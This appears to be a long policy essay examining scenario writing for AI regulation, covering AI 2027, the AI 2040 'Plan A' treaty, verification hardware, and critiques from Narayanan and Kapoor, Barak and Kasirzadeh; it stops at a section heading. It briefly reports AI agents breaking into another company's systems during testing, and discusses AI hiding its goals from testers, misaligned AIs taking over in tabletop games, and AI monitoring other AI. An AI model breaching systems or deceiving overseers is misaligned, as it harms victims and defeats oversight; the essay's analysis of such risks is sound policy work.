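*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay the AI Futures Project published while preparing *AI 2040*, turns this habit into a test. Someone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer starts from the future they expect, adds the policy, and keeps asking what happens next. At each step they also ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Other people can then challenge the scenario by asking, for example, what happens if AI turns out to be much harder to align than the writer thought, or if the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator.

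The essay gives six kinds of weakness that the test can expose:

- Some proposals only appeal to values that nobody opposes. "Democratic, multinational development of AGI" sounds good, but the person who suggests it may have nothing more specific in mind.
- Others depend on a bad analogy. Workers who lost jobs to earlier machines moved into new ones, so retraining looks like the natural response to AI. But an AI that could do all knowledge work, and then solve robotics, could also do the jobs that people retrained for.
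- A goal can have consequences that nobody has examined. "Beat China to AGI" leaves out what the US would do with a one-year lead. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks whether the US would hack China's AI programmes, bomb them, license its technology to China, or do nothing until China caught up.
- A plan may assume that somebody will ignore their own incentives. Countries that sign an agreement on AI safety would otherwise be racing, so they will probably look for ways out of it.
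- Parts of a plan may be inconsistent, such as a pause that begins before anyone has the equipment to check it.
- A policy may do nothing about the main problem, even if it helps with smaller ones.

A reader of the essay raised an obvious problem with the incentive test, which is that leaders such as Donald Trump sometimes act on ego or whim. The reader gave tariffs as an example. The authors accept that people do not always act in their own interests, and ask only that a scenario explain why when someone doesn't.

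Scenario scrutiny tests one policy against a future that the policy's supporter finds plausible, unlike GO-Science's scenario planning. Passing is a minimum requirement. Its proponents compare it to a builder's bid. A client who receives blueprints and load calculations doesn't have to hire the builder, but would be unwise to consider a bid without them. People with very different politics can use the method. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had earlier explored using scenarios to find faults in AI legislation. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the project's blog, Marsh warned that some proposals look great at first glance but fail once he traces their effects.

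Most near-term measures are modest, and the essay describes the test as most useful for grand plans. For a modest measure, it suggests a variation in which the writer adds the measure to the future they expect and sees whether the outcome changes. If the outcome stays the same, the writer invents a future in which the measure matters, then asks how likely that future is and how much they had to change the original story to reach it.

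### A liability law in the middle of a race

The essay's worked example is a law supported by many people who worry about AI. The example is set in 2027, with events unfolding as in *AI 2027*. The American company OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 internally, which speeds up its AI research 50-fold, but OpenBrain is unsure whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, has internal models only two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would cripple OpenBrain's research and give DeepCent the lead.

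Suppose Congress had passed a strict liability law in 2026, so that an AI company must pay for harm its systems cause even if it took reasonable care. The authors cannot see how the law would resolve OpenBrain's choice, and there are several reasons to agree. Agent-4 is not on sale, so there may be no injured person to sue. A lawsuit can take years, and DeepCent needs two months to catch up. OpenBrain could never pay more than it owns, which is tiny compared with the harm from losing control of a superintelligent AI, and after a takeover no court would be left to make it pay. DeepCent would also keep working in China. Executives who think that losing the race would be a disaster would probably accept the legal risk and continue.

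The authors concede that the law might have prevented some risky public releases before 2027. They also accept that someone who mainly fears criminals misusing AI will picture a different future, in which courts survive and can make OpenBrain pay for the damage. A supporter can also answer that liability was only meant to deal with part of the problem, alongside other laws. The authors accept that answer too ("This is also fine!"), but they would still like supporters to check how much difference the law makes.

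The concession matters because the essay contains two standards. By its definition, a policy passes if there is a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and a liability law passes easily. A few pages later, the essay calls it "a big red flag" if a writer can't produce a scenario in which the policies "solve the hard problems", and a liability law fails that test. A legislator considering a bill needs a standard between these two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sees a 40% chance of a race in which the law changes nothing, and a 60% chance of slower futures in which it prevents one serious accident in ten. The possibility of a race then reduces the law's expected benefit by two-fifths. That is a poor reason to vote against the law, though it is a reason to want other laws as well.

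The example also skips the period between the law's passage and the crisis, when a liability law would have most of its effect. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the victim could sue, a court could hear the case, and OpenAI had money to pay damages. A company that expects to pay damages for small escapes has a reason to build the monitoring it would need to catch a large one. That incentive might not be enough to change OpenBrain's decision, but a fair scenario would include it.

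### How a distant treaty led to a present request

The authors' best evidence that writing scenarios works comes from their own drafting. They wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI better at programming than the best human engineers. Each country would need to check that the other had stopped, and the authors realised that much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They therefore added a crash programme to build it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. This also changed what they wanted governments to do now.

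The equipment has to show an inspector what a data centre is doing, because the same chips can train new AI models or run existing ones for customers (inference). Kokotajlo told Lawfare that limiting the bandwidth between chips would make training extremely inefficient without disrupting service to customers. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, he described a more ambitious device. Chinese auditors would bring a sealed machine running their own AI to an American data centre. The AI would examine everything, report only whether the Americans were breaking the rules, and then be wiped along with its hardware. American auditors would do the same in China. He estimated that the first round of simpler equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and that the equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of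 each new data centre.

When the interviewer said that the plan required technology that did not yet exist at scale, Kokotajlo replied, "That's not true." He said inspectors could touch the chips today and confirm that they were cold and switched off, but the chips would earn nothing, possibly for six to 18 months, while engineers built better verification equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports him on the practical point. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location are the high-tech alternative. A pause could therefore start before the better equipment exists, although that equipment would make it much cheaper.

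The example shows that the authors corrected their own priorities, not that they discovered something new. Other researchers had already studied verification without writing a scenario. Still, a government could fund this work now, without waiting for a treaty or even wanting one, and it is hard to get from "we need international cooperation" to a budget for bandwidth limiters without working out the steps in between.

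The project's tabletop games produced a similar lesson. Kokotajlo recalled games in which players cut the total computing power for AI but could not see what companies used the rest for. Few researchers could work with the AIs, so alignment improved little in several years. Then a new administration lifted the limits, development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over. Something like this happened roughly twice. These games count against limiting computing power and doing nothing else, although the players and organisers probably shared many assumptions about how AI would behave.

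### The plan in *AI 2040*

The 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what its authors call "the least bad plan we currently know of". Because they wrote it as a recommendation, they assume that the US government takes their advice. They then try to predict the consequences, assuming that all other countries act in their own interests and try to cheat when they would benefit from it.

In the story, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which does little to change the situation. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, the new president proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their large purchases of AI chips, the two countries inspect each other's data centres, and nobody starts a new training run until monitoring equipment is in place. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles:

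- Governments slow AI development whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe.
- Companies make nearly all AI research public, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Firms in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no company or president controls the only powerful AI.
- If the deal collapses, the countries can destroy the data centres they built under it.

The last and strangest principle comes from asking what would happen if the deal broke down. After a few years of cooperation, the world would have far more chips. Kokotajlo guesses that the speed of AI research grows with roughly the square root of computing power, so ten times the power makes research about three times as fast, and a hundred times the power makes it about ten times as fast. A resumed race would therefore be faster than the one the deal had interrupted. One proposed safeguard is remote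 kill switches. In case someone sabotages those, another proposal is for the US to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where the other's army could easily reach them.

Development pauses again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, and researchers use those systems to study alignment. In 2040 people hand over more and more control, and work on superintelligence begins cautiously.

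The authors do not think Plan A is likely. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collected their estimates, which ranged from 3% to 15% for Plan A and from 25% to 50% for an almost unrestrained race. After the July hack, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for the race from 30% to 20%. His co-author Eli Lifland estimated a 72% chance that humanity would avoid an AI takeover under Plan A and a 25% chance in the race, but stressed that he had little confidence in the exact numbers.

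In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, argues that it is worth publishing even though it will probably not happen, because it gives voters a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. He also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis, when people adopt whatever plausible plan is ready. This argument applies equally well to modest laws, since a draft bill on incident reporting can also be kept ready until an accident makes it popular.

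### Which parts a government could adopt now

Much of Plan A needs China's agreement. The table separates those parts from the ones that don't. It is based mostly on Kokotajlo's comments to 80,000 Hours about what the US could do by itself.

| Part of the plan | What it would involve | Does it need a deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about AI models | Companies publish the values they train into their models and tell government auditors more; the law protects whistleblowers | No |
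| Government expertise | Agencies hire specialists who can test models and judge a company's safety case | No |
| Chip tracking | Intelligence agencies find out where advanced chips are; the government enforces export controls or repeals them | No |
| Limits on research computing | Companies use most of their computing power to serve customers | No |
| Verification equipment | Governments pay for prototypes and warn builders that new data centres may need them | No, but a deal is its main use |
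| Training pause | Both countries stop new training runs | Yes |
| Foreign inspection | Each country lets the other's inspectors into data centres and chip factories | Yes |
| Full research transparency | Companies publish almost everything about how they build AI | In practice yes, since the US would otherwise give its methods away |
| Destructible data centres | Rivals hold kill switches, or armies are close enough to seize the site | Yes |

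The first three rows are ordinary near-term measures that someone who has never worried about extinction could support. A limit on research computing is more ambitious. Congress could pass one, but an agency would have to define "research", measure it inside data centres and stop companies from relabelling research as something else. Kokotajlo concedes that the idea is "somewhat ambitious" but thinks it is more feasible than people in Washington expect.

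He now regrets that nothing important happens domestically in *AI 2040* before the deal with China. He told 80,000 Hours that he would rather have shown the US regulating its own companies first. The US would be more convincing if it asked China to copy rules that the US had already accepted, and those rules would provide some protection even if AI advanced faster than the negotiations. He changed his mind mostly because of feedback from readers.

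This reversal is evidence on both sides of the question of whether scenarios help near-term regulation. Because the sequence of events was written down, readers could point to a specific mistake, and the author corrected it within weeks. But the mistake was to treat domestic law as a minor prelude to a treaty, which critics of these scenarios would have predicted. It was still there after a year of drafting.

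The correction soon led to proposals. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August with tentative ideas for domestic law, which Hamamoto summarises as four options:

- Congress could temporarily stop companies from improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally.
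- It could set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that others can see.
- Companies could use only older models to automate AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors could enforce a maximum level of risk.

The group said the government could require a slower pace with "essentially no further preparation". That may be true of an order to stop, but a rule that sets percentages would need auditors who know how AI companies divide their computing power.

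By 30 September the list was down to two requests, which Kokotajlo (2026) made to a Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. It did not include the treaty with China that is at the centre of the 90-page scenario. His first request was for much more transparency. He complained that METR, an independent evaluator, had been able to examine only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had spent just six days on the premises. His second was for companies to redirect computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development. He suggested something like 10%, with the rest going to customers, safety research and lower prices.

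### What the authors admit

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists the method's drawbacks. A story cannot easily show which parts its author is sure of, because nobody writes "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers also cannot tell which details the argument depends on, so they may spend their time on trivial ones. The authors try to fix both problems with footnotes and supplements. A busy official may not read those, or the story, and the authors accept that such a reader needs a short list of main points.

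Writing in detail can also make an author too confident. Someone who has described a future month by month may forget how much the description leaves out, and may think that future more probable because it is easy to imagine. The authors think relying too much on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk. They recommend choosing policies that would work in many plausible futures and writing several scenarios that start from different assumptions.

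That advice is hard to apply to *AI 2040*. Its short alternative scenarios include sabotage of China's programme and an indefinite halt, but nearly all of them assume that superintelligence is close. A measure can do well in every scenario and still be a poor choice if AI progress slows down.

### "Selective Optimism" and other objections

The most probing criticism comes from Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped the authors with their drafts. In his essay "Selective Optimism", he argues that *AI 2040* is an optimistic forecast, somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation, and that readers cannot tell which events the authors want and which they merely expect. His main example is the handover of power to AIs in 2040, which could be the best future the authors can imagine or only the best they think politicians would accept. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover, and he advised removing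 the dates so that nobody would read 2040 as a target.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he felt "a bit bad" about the confusion over which parts of the story are predictions and which are recommendations. His rule is that everything is a prediction except the main recommendations, which a supplement lists. Some cases are still unclear. For example, the story's government pays a dividend to every citizen and a smaller one to foreigners. The authors recommend dividends and foreign aid, but the gap between the two payments is a prediction, and they would like it to be narrower. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a mostly sympathetic survey of the responses, adds that any story has to follow one path, and that critics would have mocked a scenario without dates.

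The replies work for a patient reader but are less help to a legislator who hears about the plan second-hand. The same survey predicts that most people will encounter the plan as a few short phrases, and Axios reduced it to advice to "slow everything down". A fragment that short loses most of whatever precision the plan gained from its length, so a legislator may learn more from Kokotajlo's five-minute testimony.

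Ngo also objects that the scenario treats a race with China as natural, and could help cause one by making restraint look naive. He expects AI to disrupt politics inside both countries so badly that their leaders become cautious, and he thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation. Kokotajlo replied in the Lawfare interview that policymakers in Washington already think in terms of a race, so the authors wanted to start from there and offer a way out. He also said of Ngo, "maybe he's right about that".

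Other critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy Lee found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start, because he doubts that superintelligence would bring near-unlimited power. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, focuses on the economics and asks how much a weak economic argument should reduce a reader's trust in the policy advice. In the scenario, the US economy grows by about 50% in 2032, against roughly 3% in a normal year. The answer depends on the policy. Paying generous dividends would require something like that growth, but protecting whistleblowers and tracking chips would not. Lee's doubt is more fundamental, and the survey of responses concedes that anyone who shares it should oppose Plan A.

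Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts the danger but thinks Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, is too weak. He called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he expects people who rely on AI to solve alignment to reach wrong answers and proceed anyway. He favours a complete shutdown and hopes that trying Plan A would at least produce enough alarming evidence to bring one about. The authors are sympathetic, but they expect a shutdown agreement to collapse within a decade or so and the race to restart with less safety research done.

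Some also object that the plan would reduce freedom, since governments would track almost every advanced chip. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replied that the direct effect would probably be to raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. He also asked why paperwork for chip factories should lead to tyranny when paperwork in other industries has not. That reasonably answers the concern about factories, but inspectors and monitoring devices inside every large data centre go well beyond paperwork.

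Even friendly readers wondered what a politician was supposed to do with the document. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a favourable review, describes it as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, one reader could not work out who such scenarios were for, and another guessed that they are read by politicians' staff and raise their authors' standing as advisers. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a supporter asked whether there was any bill he could urge his representatives to back. A scenario can show a legislator what a law would have to achieve, but someone still has to write the definitions, choose the agency and set the penalties.

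## The case that scenarios lead to the wrong rules

A law based on a scenario relies on that scenario's assumption about where the danger lies. Restricting the technology to a few closely monitored organisations, or forbidding it, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, makes sense if the danger is one AI that nobody can control. But a law that concentrates the technology makes matters worse if the danger is a handful of companies or officials with too much power. The critics in this section object that stories about superintelligence push governments towards controlling the technology itself. They don't object to thinking about the future, and some write scenarios themselves.

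Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who sues AI companies over copyright, takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. But he writes in *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) that science-fiction scenarios are mainly "a vessel for fear" and "don't illuminate paths to realistic policy change". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known attempt to describe an alternative.

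### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, appeared in April 2025, less than two weeks after *AI 2027*. In the essay, "normal" means that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that it will change society over decades. It does not mean unimportant, since the essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

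They argue that AI methods advance quickly, but companies are slower to build products with them and people are slower to change how they work. Factories had electric dynamos for nearly 40 years before the gains in productivity became clear, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. AI systems also learn slowly when their mistakes could cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because nobody could safely let unreliable cars practise on thousands of roads. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

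If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, regulators have time, and most of the work belongs to the agencies that already oversee medicine, aviation or transport. They treat even a race to cut corners on safety as an old problem. American meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies competed this way until regulation made them pay for their own accidents.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, replied that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to adopt software that predicts sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any formal decision by their institutions. The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, politicians and the military, and an AI company does not need permission to use its own model for research.

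Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, think AI's risks come mainly from its deployment and not from its development. An incident in July 2026 is a serious problem for that view, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while they were still being tested. A regulator that supervised AI only in hospitals and on roads would have had no reason to monitor that test.

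### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it, export controls on chips, or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from an accident or attack, whoever causes it.

A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so restricting the model either blocks honest customers or fails to stop criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training, however, help against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The equivalent defenses against biological weapons are screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

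Restriction also creates problems. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. If only a few suppliers remain, a flaw in one model affects every product that depends on it, much as worms once spread through computers running Windows. And a government that has relied on restriction has few other defenses when somebody steals a model.

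In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted most of this for the economy but not for safety. He argued that AI's unforeseeable dangers justified "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They suggest that a rule is extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency order. They argue that the more of these features a rule has, the stronger its justification must be. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, though encryption later made online banking possible.

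The most important number in their argument is the length of the lead that a restriction can protect. They think open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so a restriction gains only that much time. They concede that those months may be useful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the American government is bad at resilience, which requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict companies. This is awkward for their argument, because restriction may be the worse policy in principle and still be the only one that a particular government can carry out. They would rather repair the government, though they accept that this is hard.

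### Choosing a policy when experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect evidence to settle the argument over superintelligence soon. They also think compromise is unlikely to work, because some measures that reduce one danger increase another. Open models, for example, spread power more widely but could also put an uncontrollable AI in everyone's hands.

A common way to decide under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing law prevents 100 units of harm if superintelligence is coming and causes 5 units of harm through lost competition if it isn't. If *p* is the probability of superintelligence, the law is worth passing when 100*p* exceeds 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above roughly 4.8%. A legislator who believes a forecaster's 1% should vote against the law, and one who believes another forecaster's 20%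 should vote for it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that there is no record of events similar to AI catastrophe, and no precise model, from which to derive *p*. Estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude, so the calculation doesn't resolve the disagreement.

They would instead choose policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They would also avoid restricting freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject, and would pay for research and monitoring that reduce the uncertainty. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

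- Broad protection for society, such as support for a free press and fair labour markets.
- Capacity to make policy, such as technical expertise in government and transparency from developers.
- Specific safeguards that help in any future, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- Measures that help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as open models and competition between regulators.

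The first three groups pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test. The fourth fails it by definition, but they still advise governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can do that with a subsidy but not with an open model, because it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. On open models, Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore betting that superintelligence is unlikely, though they decline to give a probability.

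Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. Astronomers ruled out an impact in this way after an asteroid briefly seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The AI Futures Project conceded that the risk of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than the risk of nuclear war, but called this mostly a difference of degree, since forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. The group also pointed out that in early March 2020 many people thought a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about. This is a fair reply to anyone who would wait for proof, but only a partial one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want a good deal of preparation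 whether or not the risk proves real.

### What changed in November 2026

The 2025 essay called the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. It only briefly discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, and predicted a gradual increase in automated research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit that will study recursive self-improvement as one of its main subjects. They now call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations, more than capabilities, will determine how fast society changes.

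They chart opinions about AI on two axes, one for how seriously people take the technology's potential and one for how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and resist self-driving cars even where the cars are safer than human drivers. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

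Kapoor and colleagues' main example is drug development. They agree with the sceptical view that slow clinical trials prevent AI from quickly curing most diseases, but ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. In 2025 they treated slow institutions mostly as a reason for calm. They now treat them as a reason for "dramatic institutional change", a phrase that fits awkwardly with the word "normal". But they want to change hospitals, courts and agencies, not who may build AI.

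They report a "growing chasm" in automated research between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests with better models, which is sensible because such results can go out of date quickly. The rejections may also be less reassuring than they look. An AI company might get much of the acceleration in *AI 2027* from agents that cannot write a good paper, because a computer can easily check whether new code trains a model faster.

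### The price of compliance

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, published a more hostile version of the complaint. The writer calls *AI 2027* a "marketing project" for activists who want licences for AI developers and limits on computing power. The economic argument is that compliance is largely a fixed cost, which a large firm can easily absorb but a start-up may not survive, so strict rules protect the companies they are meant to restrain. The economist Will Rinehart estimated that existing AI rules cost between $4 billion and $177 billion, and that a single federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours, more than half of one employee's working year.

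The higher estimate is about 44 times the lower one, and neither includes the licences and computing limits that the writer fears most. The point about fixed costs is sound if every developer needs a licence, but weak if a rule covers only companies that spend billions of dollars on training. Treating *AI 2027* as a case for licensing is also odd, since its publisher said it was not recommending any policy.

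The writer thought that AI progress was slowing down, and that was wrong. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had refuted a conjecture in geometry that had stood for 80 years, as Boaz Barak noted in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*

### Bad outcomes as an argument for narrow rules

Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, supposes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly by about 2030 and asks what could have caused it. Terrorists or hackers might have misused AI, or people might have lost control of it. A few people might have used it to take over a democracy, or authoritarian countries might have gained an advantage over democratic ones. But he thinks the most likely cause, if things do go badly, is a "hot mess" of several smaller failures.

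In his example, voters blame AI for job losses, and the construction of data centres slows. Companies then reserve their scarce computing power for the richest customers. After terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack, the US government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only the companies and the security services have the best AI. Rumours about it spread, and China starts a secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. The emergency restriction is one of the steps towards the war, although it looks prudent when the government adopts it.

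Barak concludes that governments have to balance control of AI against its distribution, because too much of either leads to one of his bad endings. He wants safety rules "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". He supports screening DNA orders, strengthening cybersecurity, and updating the law so that officials cannot use AI for mass surveillance. He would also give powerful AI to the bodies that oversee the government. He suggests using AI monitors, with strict limits on what they may report, to detect misuse without letting people read private conversations.

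He discusses a pause more carefully than most. He lists six activities that it might cover, from training new models to serving existing ones, and points out that halting only new models could intensify the race for customers while the halt lasted. He still considers a verified pause an option, and he writes on Windows on Theory that he was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040* calls for open research and broad access to AI. In *AI 2040*, governments watch the chips closely, but firms in many countries also catch up with the leaders. A scenario about superintelligence can therefore lead to rules that spread power as well as rules that concentrate it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor claim that defending against superintelligence means concentrating power.

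Narrowly tailored rules work best for measurable risks. A regulator can count unscreened DNA orders, but the danger in *AI 2027* is an AI that hides its goals from the people who test it. Barak responds that current models misread tasks or pursue them too eagerly, but do not secretly pursue unrelated aims, so one AI can still monitor another. He expects warning signs if that changes, but admits that he cannot rule out scheming in more capable models. He also says that his views are not OpenAI's, though they don't seem to conflict with the company's interest in selling AI to the public.

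### When resilience might come too late

The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, does not reject the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. In its reply, it calls early methods of controlling AI "invaluable in buying us time" but expects them to fail against a superintelligence. It compares this to computer security, where a good password stops an ordinary criminal but not a national intelligence agency. Countries that worry about foreign spies also check whether their own staff are loyal, and the project sees alignment as the equivalent for AI.

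The disagreement is substantive because it depends on whether defenders get new tools as soon as attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is programs that find software flaws at a scale no human can match. These have been free for years, and they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. But in *AI 2027*, the AI available to the public is months behind the leading company's. If that company loses control of its newest AI, or somebody steals it, a hospital has to defend itself with an older model. This disadvantage is greater when capabilities rise faster.

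Neither side predicts a literal jump. The AI Futures Project says its curves are continuous but very steep, and argues that being continuous doesn't make them safe. The practical issue is whether society has enough time to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals and power companies need three years to improve their defences, but AI can defeat their current ones in one year. The improved defences would then arrive two years late. If open models are only six months behind the best AI, restricting access to the best AI gives hospitals and power companies at most six more months, which is still not enough.

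This example shows the difference between two policies that critics of scenarios often treat as one. A licence or an export control changes who has the technology, whereas a limit on automated research, like the one Daniel Kokotajlo asked the Senate for, could lengthen the one year. Narayanan and Kapoor's points about leaks and monopolies count mainly against licences and export controls. Their better argument against limiting automated research is that society may not need the extra time.

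### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

Both sides in that exchange mostly imagine an existential catastrophe as something a very powerful AI does. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

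Her illustration is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals get into important networks through badly secured household devices, and democracies spy on their citizens much as dictatorships do. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

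If Kasirzadeh is right, a law against deepfakes or insecure devices also reduces existential risk, which weakens the claim that attention to extinction must come at the expense of present harms. Legislators would still sometimes have to choose between the two, because she accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. They would need to know which harms damage society's ability to recover and how close those harms are to a dangerous threshold. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need better methods to find this out.

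She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted the whole planet. But the world recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that trouble spreads quickly than that a collapse would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see her concerns as similar to their own, think such risks are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also worry less about attackers than about companies' ordinary pursuit of profit.

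Kasirzadeh would have regulators in each sector track the harms and share their data, as financial regulators do to spot risks to the whole financial system. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, she would add centralised control of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons.

### Shared and disputed measures

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground with *AI 2027* was hard to find. Two months later they and three members of the *AI 2027* team published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Both groups supported transparency from developers, independent audits and a government able to track the industry. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems by itself, and that nobody should allow recursive self-improvement without monitoring.

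None of these measures requires agreement about whether or when superintelligence will arrive. But agreement on the measures themselves has not been enough to get them adopted. In their 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research.

The table compares the main views. City Journal has no column because its writer opposes rules without proposing any. A dash means the writers took no clear position.

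| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | Barak | AI Futures Project | Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency from AI companies | Yes | Yes, as a check on concentrated power | Yes | — |
| Independent audits | Yes | — | Yes | — |
| Incident reporting or tracking | Yes | — | Yes | Yes, with data shared between sectors |
| More AI expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| Better defences against cyberattacks and bioweapons | Yes, as a central defence | Yes | Useful early, but too weak against superintelligence | — |
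| Monitoring of automated AI research | Yes | Yes, partly by other AI systems | Yes, with less computing power for it | Yes, as part of central oversight |
| Wide access to powerful AI | Yes, including open models, with caution | Yes, with monitoring for misuse | Yes, within the *AI 2040* deal | — |
| Limits on who may build or hold advanced AI | No, with few exceptions | Only against specific, measurable risks | Chip tracking and inspections | Yes, under international control |
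| An international pause | Not as the main defence | Possible, if countries can verify it | Yes | — |

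## What surveys and experiments show about public concern

The distraction hypothesis is partly the claim that fear of an AI catastrophe displaces public concern about present harms. Many campaigners hope that people who understand the danger will demand regulation. Researchers can test both ideas by giving people a warning and asking what they think afterwards. For near-term measures, it also matters which warnings make people want a government to act.

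### Five headlines about extinction

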